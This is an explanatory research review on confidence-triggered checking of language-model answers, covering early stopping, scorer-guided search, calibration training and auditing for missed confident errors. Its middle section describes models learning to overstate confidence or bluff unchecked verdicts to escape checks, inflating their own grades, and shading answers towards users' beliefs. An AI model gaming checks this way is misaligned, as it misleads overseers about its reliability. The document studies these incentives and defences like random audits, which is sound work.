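Two rules with the same average accuracy can leave very different errors uncorrected. Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, used a confidence trigger when classifying politicians' interview replies as clear, ambivalent or an open refusal to answer. If the model states a confidence below 0.95, the system runs further prompts to look for reasons to change the label. With the open model GLM-4.7, the system made 457 calls for 308 replies, about half of the 924 needed to run every prompt on every reply.

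Kawada gives no accuracy for running every prompt, so the effect of skipping half the calls is unknown. The checks that did run lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 75.3%, but raised the competition's official measure from 55.9 to 73.0, because it gives the three labels equal weight and the first pass did badly on the rarer ones. A simple filter on the wording of the reply then cut the calls to one of the prompts from 120 to 3 and raised accuracy to 78.9%. Kawada seems to have developed and tested the filter on the same replies, so it might do worse on new ones.

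The trigger let 162 labels with a confidence of 0.95 or more through unchecked, and 31 of them (19.1%) were wrong. Those 31 were about 45% of the roughly 69 errors from the first pass. The 47% of labels that were checked contained the other 55% or so, only slightly more than a random 47% would have contained. These shares are approximate because the paper's error counts aren't fully consistent.

SEVRA's results on GSM8K show a similar gap. Selective checking cut errors from 87 to 73, but 55 of those 73 were in completed attempts, which the gate almost never checked. On MATH500, only five of the 205 original errors were in completed attempts. The gate therefore missed more than half of the errors on GSM8K and very few on MATH500, though it improved accuracy on both.

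Checking the completed GSM8K answers with this check would not have helped. Based on the published rates, the check corrected 14 of the 32 wrong truncated attempts but only two or three of the 55 wrong completed ones, and it made about 16 correct completed answers wrong. A random audit would have included some of those 55 errors, but correcting them would have required a different check.

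## Does adaptive stopping beat a fixed budget in reasoning and search?

A reasoning model does much of its checking before it answers. It reaches a result, recalculates and often gets the same answer. A system can therefore also control verification effort by deciding when the reasoning ends. It can set an advance budget, which stops the reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens, or it can stop once the answer looks final. Stopping at high confidence is a kind of confidence trigger, because the model keeps reasoning only while its confidence is low.

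### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out what a model would answer now, the system copies the reasoning so far, closes it, adds "Final answer:" and lets the model write a few tokens. If this provisional answer looks final, the system returns it. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model resumes its original reasoning.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) illustrate this in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* with a problem they gave Qwen3-32B. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years?

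| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109. The model reached it after 512 tokens and used the rest of its 1,060 tokens to confirm it. A budget of 512 tokens would have cut token use by about half.

A stopping rule based on the answers themselves would have worked poorly here. The model's first two answers were both 99, which is Allen's age today. A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would have returned that wrong answer after 128 tokens. Requiring three in a row would have given the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, saving almost none.

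*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses for comparison an ideal rule that picks the smallest tested budget that gives a correct answer, which here is 512 tokens. No real system can follow this rule because it requires knowing the correct answer.

### A fixed budget and a learned rule under the same limit

Studies of early stopping usually report how many tokens it saves compared with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues point out that a fixed budget also saves tokens, so they compared the two directly. They allowed each method to lose at most 5% of all questions, where a *lost* question is one the model would have answered correctly after full reasoning but gets wrong when it stops early.

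To apply the limit, they tried each candidate rule on questions with known answers. A rule passed only if a rule with a true loss rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of losing so few questions. With a 5% limit, even a rule that loses nothing needs at least 59 questions to pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. They tested the most cautious rules first, stopped at the first failure, then chose the passing rule that used the least compute.

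Under the learned rule, the AI model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 points. A small statistical model then combines eight features, including the number of tokens used so far, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, how often the answer has stayed the same, and how often words such as "wait" appear in the reasoning. Training this small model takes a few hundred marked questions.

The study used two Qwen3 models and two smaller models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two of the five benchmarks are new here. AQuA has multiple-choice maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Each cell shows the percentage of tokens saved by the fixed budget, then by the learned rule.

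| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | – | – |

On average, the fixed budget saved 20.5% and the learned rule 22.7%, but the difference varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed budget on GSM8K and 14.3 points less (before rounding) on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the learned rule lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points.

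Rules that used a single signal did worse than either. Dong and colleagues tried confidence, entropy, a sudden jump in confidence, and agreement between successive answers. Choosing among these four saved about 12.5% on average, but it saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the shortfall arose because testing four kinds of rule at once made the statistical test stricter, but agreement tested alone still did worse than the fixed budget in 14 combinations.

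The main reason is that signals are sometimes high when the provisional answer is wrong. Such a signal can meet a 5% limit only with a very cautious threshold, so few questions stop early. A fixed budget doesn't depend on any signal, so it shortens every long piece of reasoning. Confidence did help the learned rule on some tasks. Removing the confidence features reduced its savings by an average of 9.7 points on the Qwen3 models' GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, but increased them on MMLU-Pro for all four models.

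Fixed budgets do badly when some correct answers arrive very late. On GPQA-Diamond, one in ten of the Qwen3 models' correct answers settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget has to be long enough for these late answers, while an adaptive rule can stop sooner on the other questions.

The better choice also depends on the limit, and in 8 of the 15 combinations it changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. Price matters too, because some services charge for sending the earlier reasoning again after an interruption. When those tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, the fixed budget beat the learned rule with 14 checkpoints in every case. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test both on their own questions and use the cheaper one. With free interruptions, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly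 more than always using either method.

### Moving a rule to new questions

The limit on lost questions holds only for questions like those used to set the rule. Dong and colleagues set rules on one benchmark and applied them to another in 44 pairings. The fixed budget and the learned rule each broke the 5% limit in 18 of them. When the rules for Qwen3-8B were set on GSM8K and used on MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of the questions and the learned rule lost 21.6%.

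Nearly all the failures came from moving a rule from a task with short reasoning to one with longer reasoning. The learned rule took into account how each answer was developing, but this didn't make it safer. Resetting the budget or threshold with marked questions from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairings.

A budget set for one model may not suit another. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on maths problems with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. With almost no limit, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Models that normally used fewer tokens tended to lose less accuracy as the limit tightened.

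### Errors that the limit doesn't count

A question counts as lost only if the model answers it wrong after stopping early but would have got it right with full reasoning. Other early wrong answers don't count, however confident the model is. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen-7B's learned rule lost only 3.0% of questions, well within the limit, but about 43% of its answers were wrong. Nearly all of those would also have been wrong after full reasoning.

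This also explains much of the fixed budget's success on MMLU-Pro, where the models got 18% to 41% of questions wrong even after full reasoning. Stopping the reasoning early on those questions saves tokens and can't break the limit.

Dong and colleagues also trained the learned rule to treat stopping as safe when full reasoning would fail. That makes sense for saving tokens, since more of the same reasoning wouldn't help. But a search engine or another model might still correct the answer. A developer who took "safe to stop" to mean "no need to check" would leave these errors uncorrected.

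Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use a measure that does include them. It counts every wrong answer returned because confidence reached an upper threshold, λ₊:

$$\text{lost}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{early answer wrong, full reasoning right}\}$$

$$\text{false positive}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{early answer wrong, confidence}\ge\lambda_+\}$$

Suppose a rule stops early on 70 of 100 questions because the model is confident, and 20 of those answers are wrong. Full reasoning would have corrected only three of them, so stopping early loses correct answers on 3% of the questions, which is within a 5% limit. The rule's false-positive rate, measured over all 100 questions, is 20%. Among the 70 confident answers, the error rate is 29%.

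Under a strict limit on false positives, the model may reason to the end of its budget on questions it can't solve, because it never becomes confident enough to stop. Wang and colleagues therefore add a lower threshold that rises as the model uses more tokens. If confidence doesn't grow fast enough to stay above this threshold, the system gives up. The penalty for giving up depends on how often the model would have had the right answer at the remaining steps.

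In tests with Qwen3-8B on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, the token savings from each threshold depended on the share of questions the model could solve within its full budget. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many attempts never reached the upper threshold and used the full budget. Adding the lower threshold then saved tokens at similar accuracy.

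A system that gives up on a question can also pass it to a person or a stronger model. This doesn't help with confident errors, because they cross the upper threshold and the system accepts them.

### How confidence changes during reasoning

How a model's confidence changes as it reasons may be more informative than a single confidence score. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of provisional answers on competition maths. Correct attempts averaged about 12,000 tokens and often reached high confidence early, while wrong ones averaged more than 25,000 and their confidence tended to fluctuate. But confidence also rose over time in the wrong attempts, so late confidence was a poor way to tell them from the correct ones.

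Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends the reasoning when confidence reaches a threshold, or when signs of trouble have built up. At step *i*, with confidence *cᵢ*, it records a sign of trouble if

$$c_i+(c_i-c_{i-1})<0.55$$

The left side is what the next confidence score would be if the score changed by the same amount again. A fall from 0.8 to 0.65 counts because the projected score is 0.50, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.65 doesn't. The method adds up these signs, giving more weight to earlier ones, and stops when the total passes a second threshold.

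The table shows average accuracy and total tokens over four benchmarks. The middle column shows DEER, an earlier method that stops only when confidence is high.

| Model | Full reasoning | High confidence only | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0%, 7,514 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 |
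| Nemotron-8B | 73.2%, 5,729 | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens than DEER, but its accuracy was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower, so these averages don't show that it's better. But Hosseini and colleagues report that, at the same accuracy, it used fewer tokens on wrong attempts. Accuracy fell most for Qwen3-14B on graduate-level science, from 65.2% with full reasoning to 54.2%.

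They didn't compare the method with a fixed token budget tuned to the same accuracy. But they found that adding a 40-step limit to the rule of stopping at high confidence removed some of the wasted reasoning, so length alone accounts for part of the saving.

The finding that correct attempts become confident early also seems to conflict with the research on shortcuts described earlier, in which early confidence was a warning sign. Both could be true of different questions, since an easy problem and a misleading one can each produce an immediate, confident answer. A stopping rule that rewards early confidence would therefore need testing on misleading problems in particular.

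### Budgets predicted from the question

A system can also vary the budget without interrupting the model, by predicting how much reasoning each question needs. Damani and colleagues (2024) trained small predictors to estimate how much another attempt at a question would help, then gave extra attempts to the questions with the largest expected gains. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that adjusting computation to a problem's difficulty could work better than using the same amount on every problem.

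Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the length of reasoning. They had a model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, and asked for an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256. For each problem, this gave a curve showing how the chance of a right answer grew with the token budget. They then trained a predictor to estimate the curve from the model's activations before it began reasoning.

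The system first gives every question 16 tokens, then repeatedly gives 16 more to the question with the largest predicted gain until the tokens run out. With an average budget of up to about 96 tokens per question, this was more accurate than giving every question the same amount. Equal budgets became more accurate somewhere between 96 and 128 tokens. At that point an equal share was enough for most problems, so mistaken predictions lost more accuracy than adaptive allocation gained.

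Sorting questions into easy, medium and hard worked better than predicting the whole curve, at every budget tested. The largest gain over an equal budget was 7.9 percentage points. This is surprising because the classifier was right only 66.3% of the time, and labelling every question "medium" would have been right 58.7%. Brown and colleagues suggest that broad categories are less sensitive to prediction errors.

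When tokens were scarce, the best allocation gave most of them to easy questions, where a few more could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Hard questions got more tokens only when the budget grew. A rule that maximises total accuracy can therefore give the least effort to the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. These results come from one small model and very small token budgets. By comparison, the Qwen3 models in Dong and colleagues' study averaged 932 to 1,459 tokens on the same kind of problem.

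Some adaptive methods do better in tests than they would in practice because they use the correct answers to decide when to stop. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) keeps generating answers only for unsolved questions, but it decides whether a question is solved by comparing each answer with the known solution. In practice the system would have to rely on its own judgment, so it could stop at a wrong answer it was confident in, which can't happen in the test.

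### Search guided by a scorer

In *verifier-guided search*, a system explores several lines of reasoning. A model proposes next steps, and a scorer rates each partial solution. The system keeps the best few, extends them and repeats the process, so the scores determine where effort goes while the answer is still forming. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, describes a version that tries four next steps for each partial solution and continues for up to 20 steps.

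If the scorer overrates a wrong branch, the search can discard the right one. Suppose there is one right continuation and three wrong ones at each step, and each wrong one has an independent 5% chance of scoring higher than the right one. If the search keeps only the best branch, the right path survives ten steps with probability

$$0.95^{3\times10}\approx0.21$$

Keeping the best two branches raises this to about 66%, because the right branch is now dropped only if two wrong ones outscore it at the same step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) also finds that keeping more branches reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping more branches helps less when the scorer makes the same mistake about several of them.

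Search guided by a scorer can lose its advantage as computation increases. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat repeated independent attempts when there were few attempts, but fell behind as the number grew. Scorers sometimes ranked every valid partial solution too low, so the search dropped them all.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) tried to call the scorer less often. Simple rules first reject impossible steps, such as those that use an undefined symbol. A ranking model that uses less compute than the scorer then orders the remaining steps, and the scorer checks only the top few. How many it checks varies from one point in the solution to the next.

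| Method on MATH | Scorer calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with a fixed width of four | 64 | 51.8% |
| Check every proposed step | 64 | 45.0% |
| Reject impossible steps, check the rest | 58 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the steps, check a fixed number | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The abstract gives the saving as 44%, but using 44.8 calls instead of 64 saves 30%. Qu credits the last improvement in the table to varying the number of checks. However, the full method also adds a learned part to the ranking, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

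The rule for varying the checks is also puzzling. Qu argues that a point in the solution should get more checks when several candidates have similar scores. But the formula uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty, so unless its adjustable constant is negative, it allows fewer checks when the scores are close together.

Qu's system adds the best step the scorer accepts to the solution and moves on. It tries again or goes back only if the scorer rejects every step it checks, so a wrong step with a high score can become the basis for everything that follows. A right step can also go unchecked because the ranking model placed it too low. That model learned from the scorer's verdicts, so it may share the scorer's mistakes. Qu doesn't report how often either problem occurs.

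A system can avoid discarding branches early by finishing every attempt before scoring any. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and score each solution up to 50 times. With this fixed, very large budget, the model solved 8 of 15 competition problems, compared with 4 when it chose the most common answer.

On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The right solution scored 98%, while solutions ending in 1 scored 36%. But 11 solutions gave another wrong answer, 6, and scored 76%. If a guided search had dropped the one right solution partway through, the highest-scoring answer left would have been wrong.

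## What happens when a model is trained under a confidence trigger?

A model trained under a confidence trigger may learn to overstate its confidence if the reward favours answers that go unchecked. No one seems to have published a direct test of this. The concern rests on an argument about incentives, supported by experiments with similar rewards.

### When overstating pays

Finlay and colleagues trained honest confidence with a penalty on the squared gap between the stated number and the result (1 or 0), known as the *Brier score*. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

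$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The model can't avoid the first term, but the second is zero if it states its true chance. A model with a true chance of 0.75 that states 0.95 loses an extra 0.2², or 0.04. If escaping a check is worth more than 0.04, overstating raises its reward.

The model can avoid the check by stating 0.865, the threshold from our earlier example, instead of 0.95. The penalty for overstating is then only 0.013. If avoiding the check gains the model 0.05, the penalty for a check in that example, the model benefits from overstating whenever an answer's true chance of being correct is between about 0.64 and 0.865.

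Whether a model gains by overstating its confidence to escape a check depends on what the developer rewards. Suppose the reward counts the final answer, after any check, and subtracts a penalty for checking. In our example, checking an answer with a 0.75 chance of being right adds 0.11 to the expected reward and the penalty subtracts 0.05, so escaping the check loses 0.06. If the reward keeps the penalty but counts only the first answer, repairs add nothing and escaping gains 0.05. The incentive is much stronger if the system treats unchecked answers as right. An unchecked answer then scores 1 and a checked one scores 0.75 on average, so escaping gains 0.25 even before counting the avoided penalty.

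The model doesn't need to intend any of this. In GRPO, a common reward-based training method, the model writes several responses to the same question. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose half the responses state 0.75 and half state 0.95, and escaping is worth 0.05. The second half scores 0.01 higher on average, so training gradually makes high numbers more common.

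### What economists know about audits

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which someone reports private information and checking the report costs money. Robert Townsend (1979) analysed a lender who has to pay to verify a borrower's income. In the simplest version, the borrower owes a fixed repayment, and the lender verifies only when the borrower reports too little income to pay it. The lender checks low reports because the borrower has an incentive to understate income. A confidence trigger does the opposite, since it checks low confidence and lets high confidence through, even though the model has an incentive to overstate its confidence. Townsend's borrower has to make the fixed repayment to avoid verification, whereas only the calibration penalty deters a model from overstating its confidence to avoid a check, and that penalty may be too small.

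Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed that auditing reports at random can be better than auditing every report of a given kind, because the risk of a penalty deters false reports with fewer audits. That suggests auditing some high-confidence answers too. Fahad Khalil (1997) studied the case where the auditor can't commit to auditing. If everyone reported honestly, the auditor would have no reason to audit, but without audits people would gain by reporting falsely, so some false reporting persists. Similarly, a developer who cancels random audits because they keep finding nothing, but continues training the model, could restore the incentive to overstate confidence.

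Some of these assumptions fit a trained model. Checks take resources, the developer can't observe the true chance directly, and the reward may depend on the report. A developer can commit to an audit rate more easily than a tax office can, because a program can hold the rate fixed and a model that is no longer training can't adapt to a lower one.

Two other assumptions of the economic models don't fit model training well. In the basic models, an audit reveals whether a report was true. Checking an AI model's answer reveals at most whether the answer was right, and honest reports of 0.95 confidence should still come with a wrong answer about one time in twenty. A developer can therefore identify overstatement only from the average over many answers. The economic models also assume that people understand the audit rule and respond to it as well as they can. Training only makes rewarded outputs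 more likely, so it can't reinforce high stated confidence on doubtful questions if the model never states it.

Selective checking could also distort the answers. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as it does in the company's advertising. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what the user already believes, even though nothing directly rewards agreement.

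Checking every answer at the same rate doesn't make honesty optimal in this model either. Even if the user checks everything, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because a more reliable source would depart further from the user's expectations. This is a mathematical result about a company that chooses its policy deliberately, not a finding about trained models. But it's a reason to doubt that random audits alone would be enough if the reward favours looking reliable over being right.

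### Experiments with similar rewards

The closest evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026). In *Honesty Is a Race*, they trained small models on tasks where one verdict was checked before it was rewarded and the other was rewarded without a check. In one task, the model had to say whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "buggy" earned *r* if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. The verdict "correct" earned *b* with no check, even if the function was buggy.

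If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, its average reward for being honest about a buggy function is *pr*, so bluffing earns more when *b* exceeds *pr*. At *p* = 0.75, honesty earns more only if *r* is more than a third larger than *b*.

This rule predicted the results fairly well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that began with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with honesty collapsed, meaning that verdicts were honest in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. In six of the seven, there was a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

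When the starting ratio was just below 1, a real check could restore the model's honesty. On a logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It recovered because the checks had taught the model to support its honest verdicts better, until those verdicts earned more reward than bluffing. In four other runs, a lottery with the same average reward at the start determined the reward for an honest verdict. Better support could not raise that reward, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

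The models that collapsed on this task still contained the information that no longer appeared in their reports. A linear probe that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted before the training still separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cutoff now misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases where bluffing was possible. If confidence inflated under a trigger in the same way, a developer might be able to grade new answers and use them to reset a probe's cutoff.

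The study shows that training can teach a model to avoid a check, but it doesn't show that a threshold inflates confidence, because these models chose between two verdicts and never stated a confidence.

A model trained on its own grades can also learn to inflate them. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its responses against a checklist and trained it on those grades. After 400 steps, its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the grades it gave itself had risen. Adding examples with known grades and a penalty for approving everything reduced the inflation.

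*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) uses something close to a confidence trigger during training. The model trains on its own most common answer to each question. When agreement among its answers is low, it first checks the leading candidates and skips the question if none passes. It doesn't run this check when agreement is high, so training could reinforce a wrong answer that most of its attempts share.

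### Rewarding honest confidence

The obvious reply is to reward calibration during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model 1 for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. A model that states its true chance *p* then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with *p*, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer that is easier to judge. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and tested on those and on six other sets.

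| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE, training task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the error was half that of ordinary training, but 0.21 is still large for a trigger that depends on a threshold. No trigger was running during training, so the result doesn't show whether this reward would outweigh an incentive to escape checks.

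Making the penalty heavier can backfire. If the penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found signs of this in Qwen 2.5 3B. On the hardest version of a similar question set, its accuracy was 9.6% after training with the double penalty, compared with 21.0% after training on correctness alone. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model trained on a confidence reward alone in a second stage learned to refuse questions and state a confidence close to zero.

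A different formula can penalise overconfidence more heavily without creating that loophole. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives a reward of *c* for a right answer stated with confidence *c*, and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If a model has a 0.75 chance of being right, stating 0.95 instead lowers its expected reward by 0.20, five times as much as under the ordinary Brier reward on the same overall scale. This formula made models less overconfident on most tasks. But on one set of maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% after training on correctness alone.

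### Training confidence and checking together

*Self-Verifying Refinement* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trains Qwen3.5-2B to solve problems and decide when to stop revising. On each turn, the model produces a solution, a verdict on it and a confidence score. The system returns the solution if it is complete, the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise the model revises its work, for up to ten turns.

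Training rewards the model for giving right answers, correcting wrong ones, keeping right ones and following the format. Four further terms apply to its judgement of each complete solution. In these terms, *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| What the term rewards or penalises | Value |
|---|---|
| Calibration | +0.5 × [1 − (*c* − *y*)²] |
| Calling a wrong answer correct | −0.8 × *c* |
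| Calling a wrong answer incorrect | +0.2 |
| Calling a right answer correct | +0.3 × *c* |

These terms don't quite reward honest confidence. If the verdict is "correct" and the true chance is *p*, the confidence that maximises the expected reward on that turn is

$$c = 2.1p-0.8$$

up to a maximum of 1. At a true chance of 0.80, the best number to state is 0.88. For a model that maximised this reward, the threshold of 0.85 would correspond to a true chance of about 0.79. The penalty on overconfident errors lowers confidence in doubtful answers, but the bonus for confident right answers raises it near the threshold.

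The method still worked well overall, averaging 56.3% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks with 2.99 turns per problem. Stopping the same trained models after a fixed number of turns gave at most 45.0%, mainly because later turns often replaced right answers with wrong ones. A majority vote over ten answers from a model with ordinary training reached 56.4%, but used twice as many tokens.

However, about two thirds of the final wrong answers had passed the confidence threshold. The system stopped early on 86.3% of problems and was wrong on roughly 35% of those, far above the maximum of 21% implied by the reward calculation. Most of the overconfidence therefore probably comes from imperfect learning, not from the shape of the reward. The penalty on overconfident errors helped. Without it, the system stopped early with a wrong answer on 33.8% of all problems, up from 29.9%, and accuracy fell to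 51.8%.

A model can also learn to connect confidence with checking without being rewarded for either. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jang, Choi and colleagues had small models answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as a confidence label. They then trained the models only to state that number, not to produce the reasoning or the answer.

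After this training, Llama-3.2-3B wrote longer answers when its confidence was low, often with phrases such as "let me double-check", and shorter ones when it was high. On GSM8K, the share of answers that included self-checking rose from under 1.5% to 20%. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.06. With random labels, accuracy was 2.1 points lower and answers were shorter, so most of the effect depended on the labels being informative.

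This amounts to a confidence trigger inside the model's own reasoning. It uses effort well when confidence predicts whether an answer is right, but a confident error may get even less checking than before. The study doesn't report how often the model checked itself before a confident error.

The labels also need to include both low and high confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), similar training of Gemma 3 4B first failed because a filter had left almost only high-confidence examples. With the filter removed, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers, but it stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 points.

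### Removing the incentive

The surest remedy is to keep the trigger out of training. *Self-Verifying Refinement* uses the trigger only after training. During training, every attempt runs for three turns whatever confidence the model states, so overstating confidence can't shorten it. Chen and colleagues did this mainly to stop early misjudgements from cutting attempts short, and they didn't compare it with training under an active trigger. Assigning checks at random during training would have the same advantage, because the model's confidence couldn't affect its chance of being checked.

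A developer who already knows the right answers to the training questions can easily apply a calibration penalty. If only a check can reveal whether an answer is right, an unchecked answer receives no such penalty. An honest report of 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.1875, so a model that avoids the check avoids that penalty as well as the deduction for the check.

Random audits of high-confidence answers can restore the missing penalty. If the system audits a fifth of them and counts each audited penalty five times, the average penalty is the same as if it checked them all, though the training signal is noisier. Audits do much less to reduce the other part of the incentive, the saving on checks. Auditing a fifth of the answers cuts the expected saving only from 0.05 to 0.04, so the developer would also have to lower or remove the charge for a check.

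Later training can bring the incentive back. A deployed system may have checked only low-confidence answers. If a developer trains the model on that system's records and treats the unchecked answers as right, confident errors will count as successes.

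## How can one test whether a trigger misses confident errors?

The most direct test is to check a random sample of the answers that the trigger doesn't flag for errors. A system's ordinary logs can't replace this test, because they record errors only in answers that someone checked.

### Why ordinary logs mislead

Suppose a trigger sends 2,000 of 10,000 answers to a checker, which finds 560 errors. If nobody looks at the other 8,000 answers, the log contains no confident errors, so the share of errors missed appears to be zero whether the trigger missed ten or a thousand.

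Users' complaints fill only part of this gap. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used on-device language model, found that its confident errors looked just like its confident right answers. With no cue that anything was wrong, users would have had little reason to complain.

Medical researchers call the same problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of the 40 have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

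That figure is far too high, because most people with normal scans never had a biopsy. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that applies the rates found in each group to everyone in that group:

$$\frac{\tfrac{50}{75}\times100}{\tfrac{50}{75}\times100+\tfrac{5}{40}\times400}=\frac{66.7}{116.7}\approx57\%$$

By this estimate, the scan misses 43% of cancers instead of 9%. The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Doctors often break this assumption by ordering biopsies for people with symptoms. A developer can meet this assumption by randomly choosing which answers to mark.

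The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The equivalent in research on decisions is the *selective labels* problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) using bail hearings, where a court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender that wanted to test an AI system on its past loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there were no such records when the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

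A trigger's log is lopsided in the same way. If the system has checked every answer below 0.95, the log can show how many errors would have been missed by lowering the threshold to 0.80, but not how many more would be caught by raising it. The developer can still mark stored answers later to fill in the missing results. The court and the lender don't have that option, since nobody can find out, for example, what a detained defendant would have done.

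Error rates from selective checks can still be useful if they aren't applied to unchecked answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for mistakes in the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions that a search-based checker examined. The paper reports this as the error rate among those questions only, not as an estimate for the whole benchmarks.

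### A random audit

To audit the trigger in our example, the developer draws 400 of the 8,000 unchecked answers at random and compares each with the correct answer. If 12 are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 3%, so the best estimate is that the trigger missed 240 errors (3% of 8,000).

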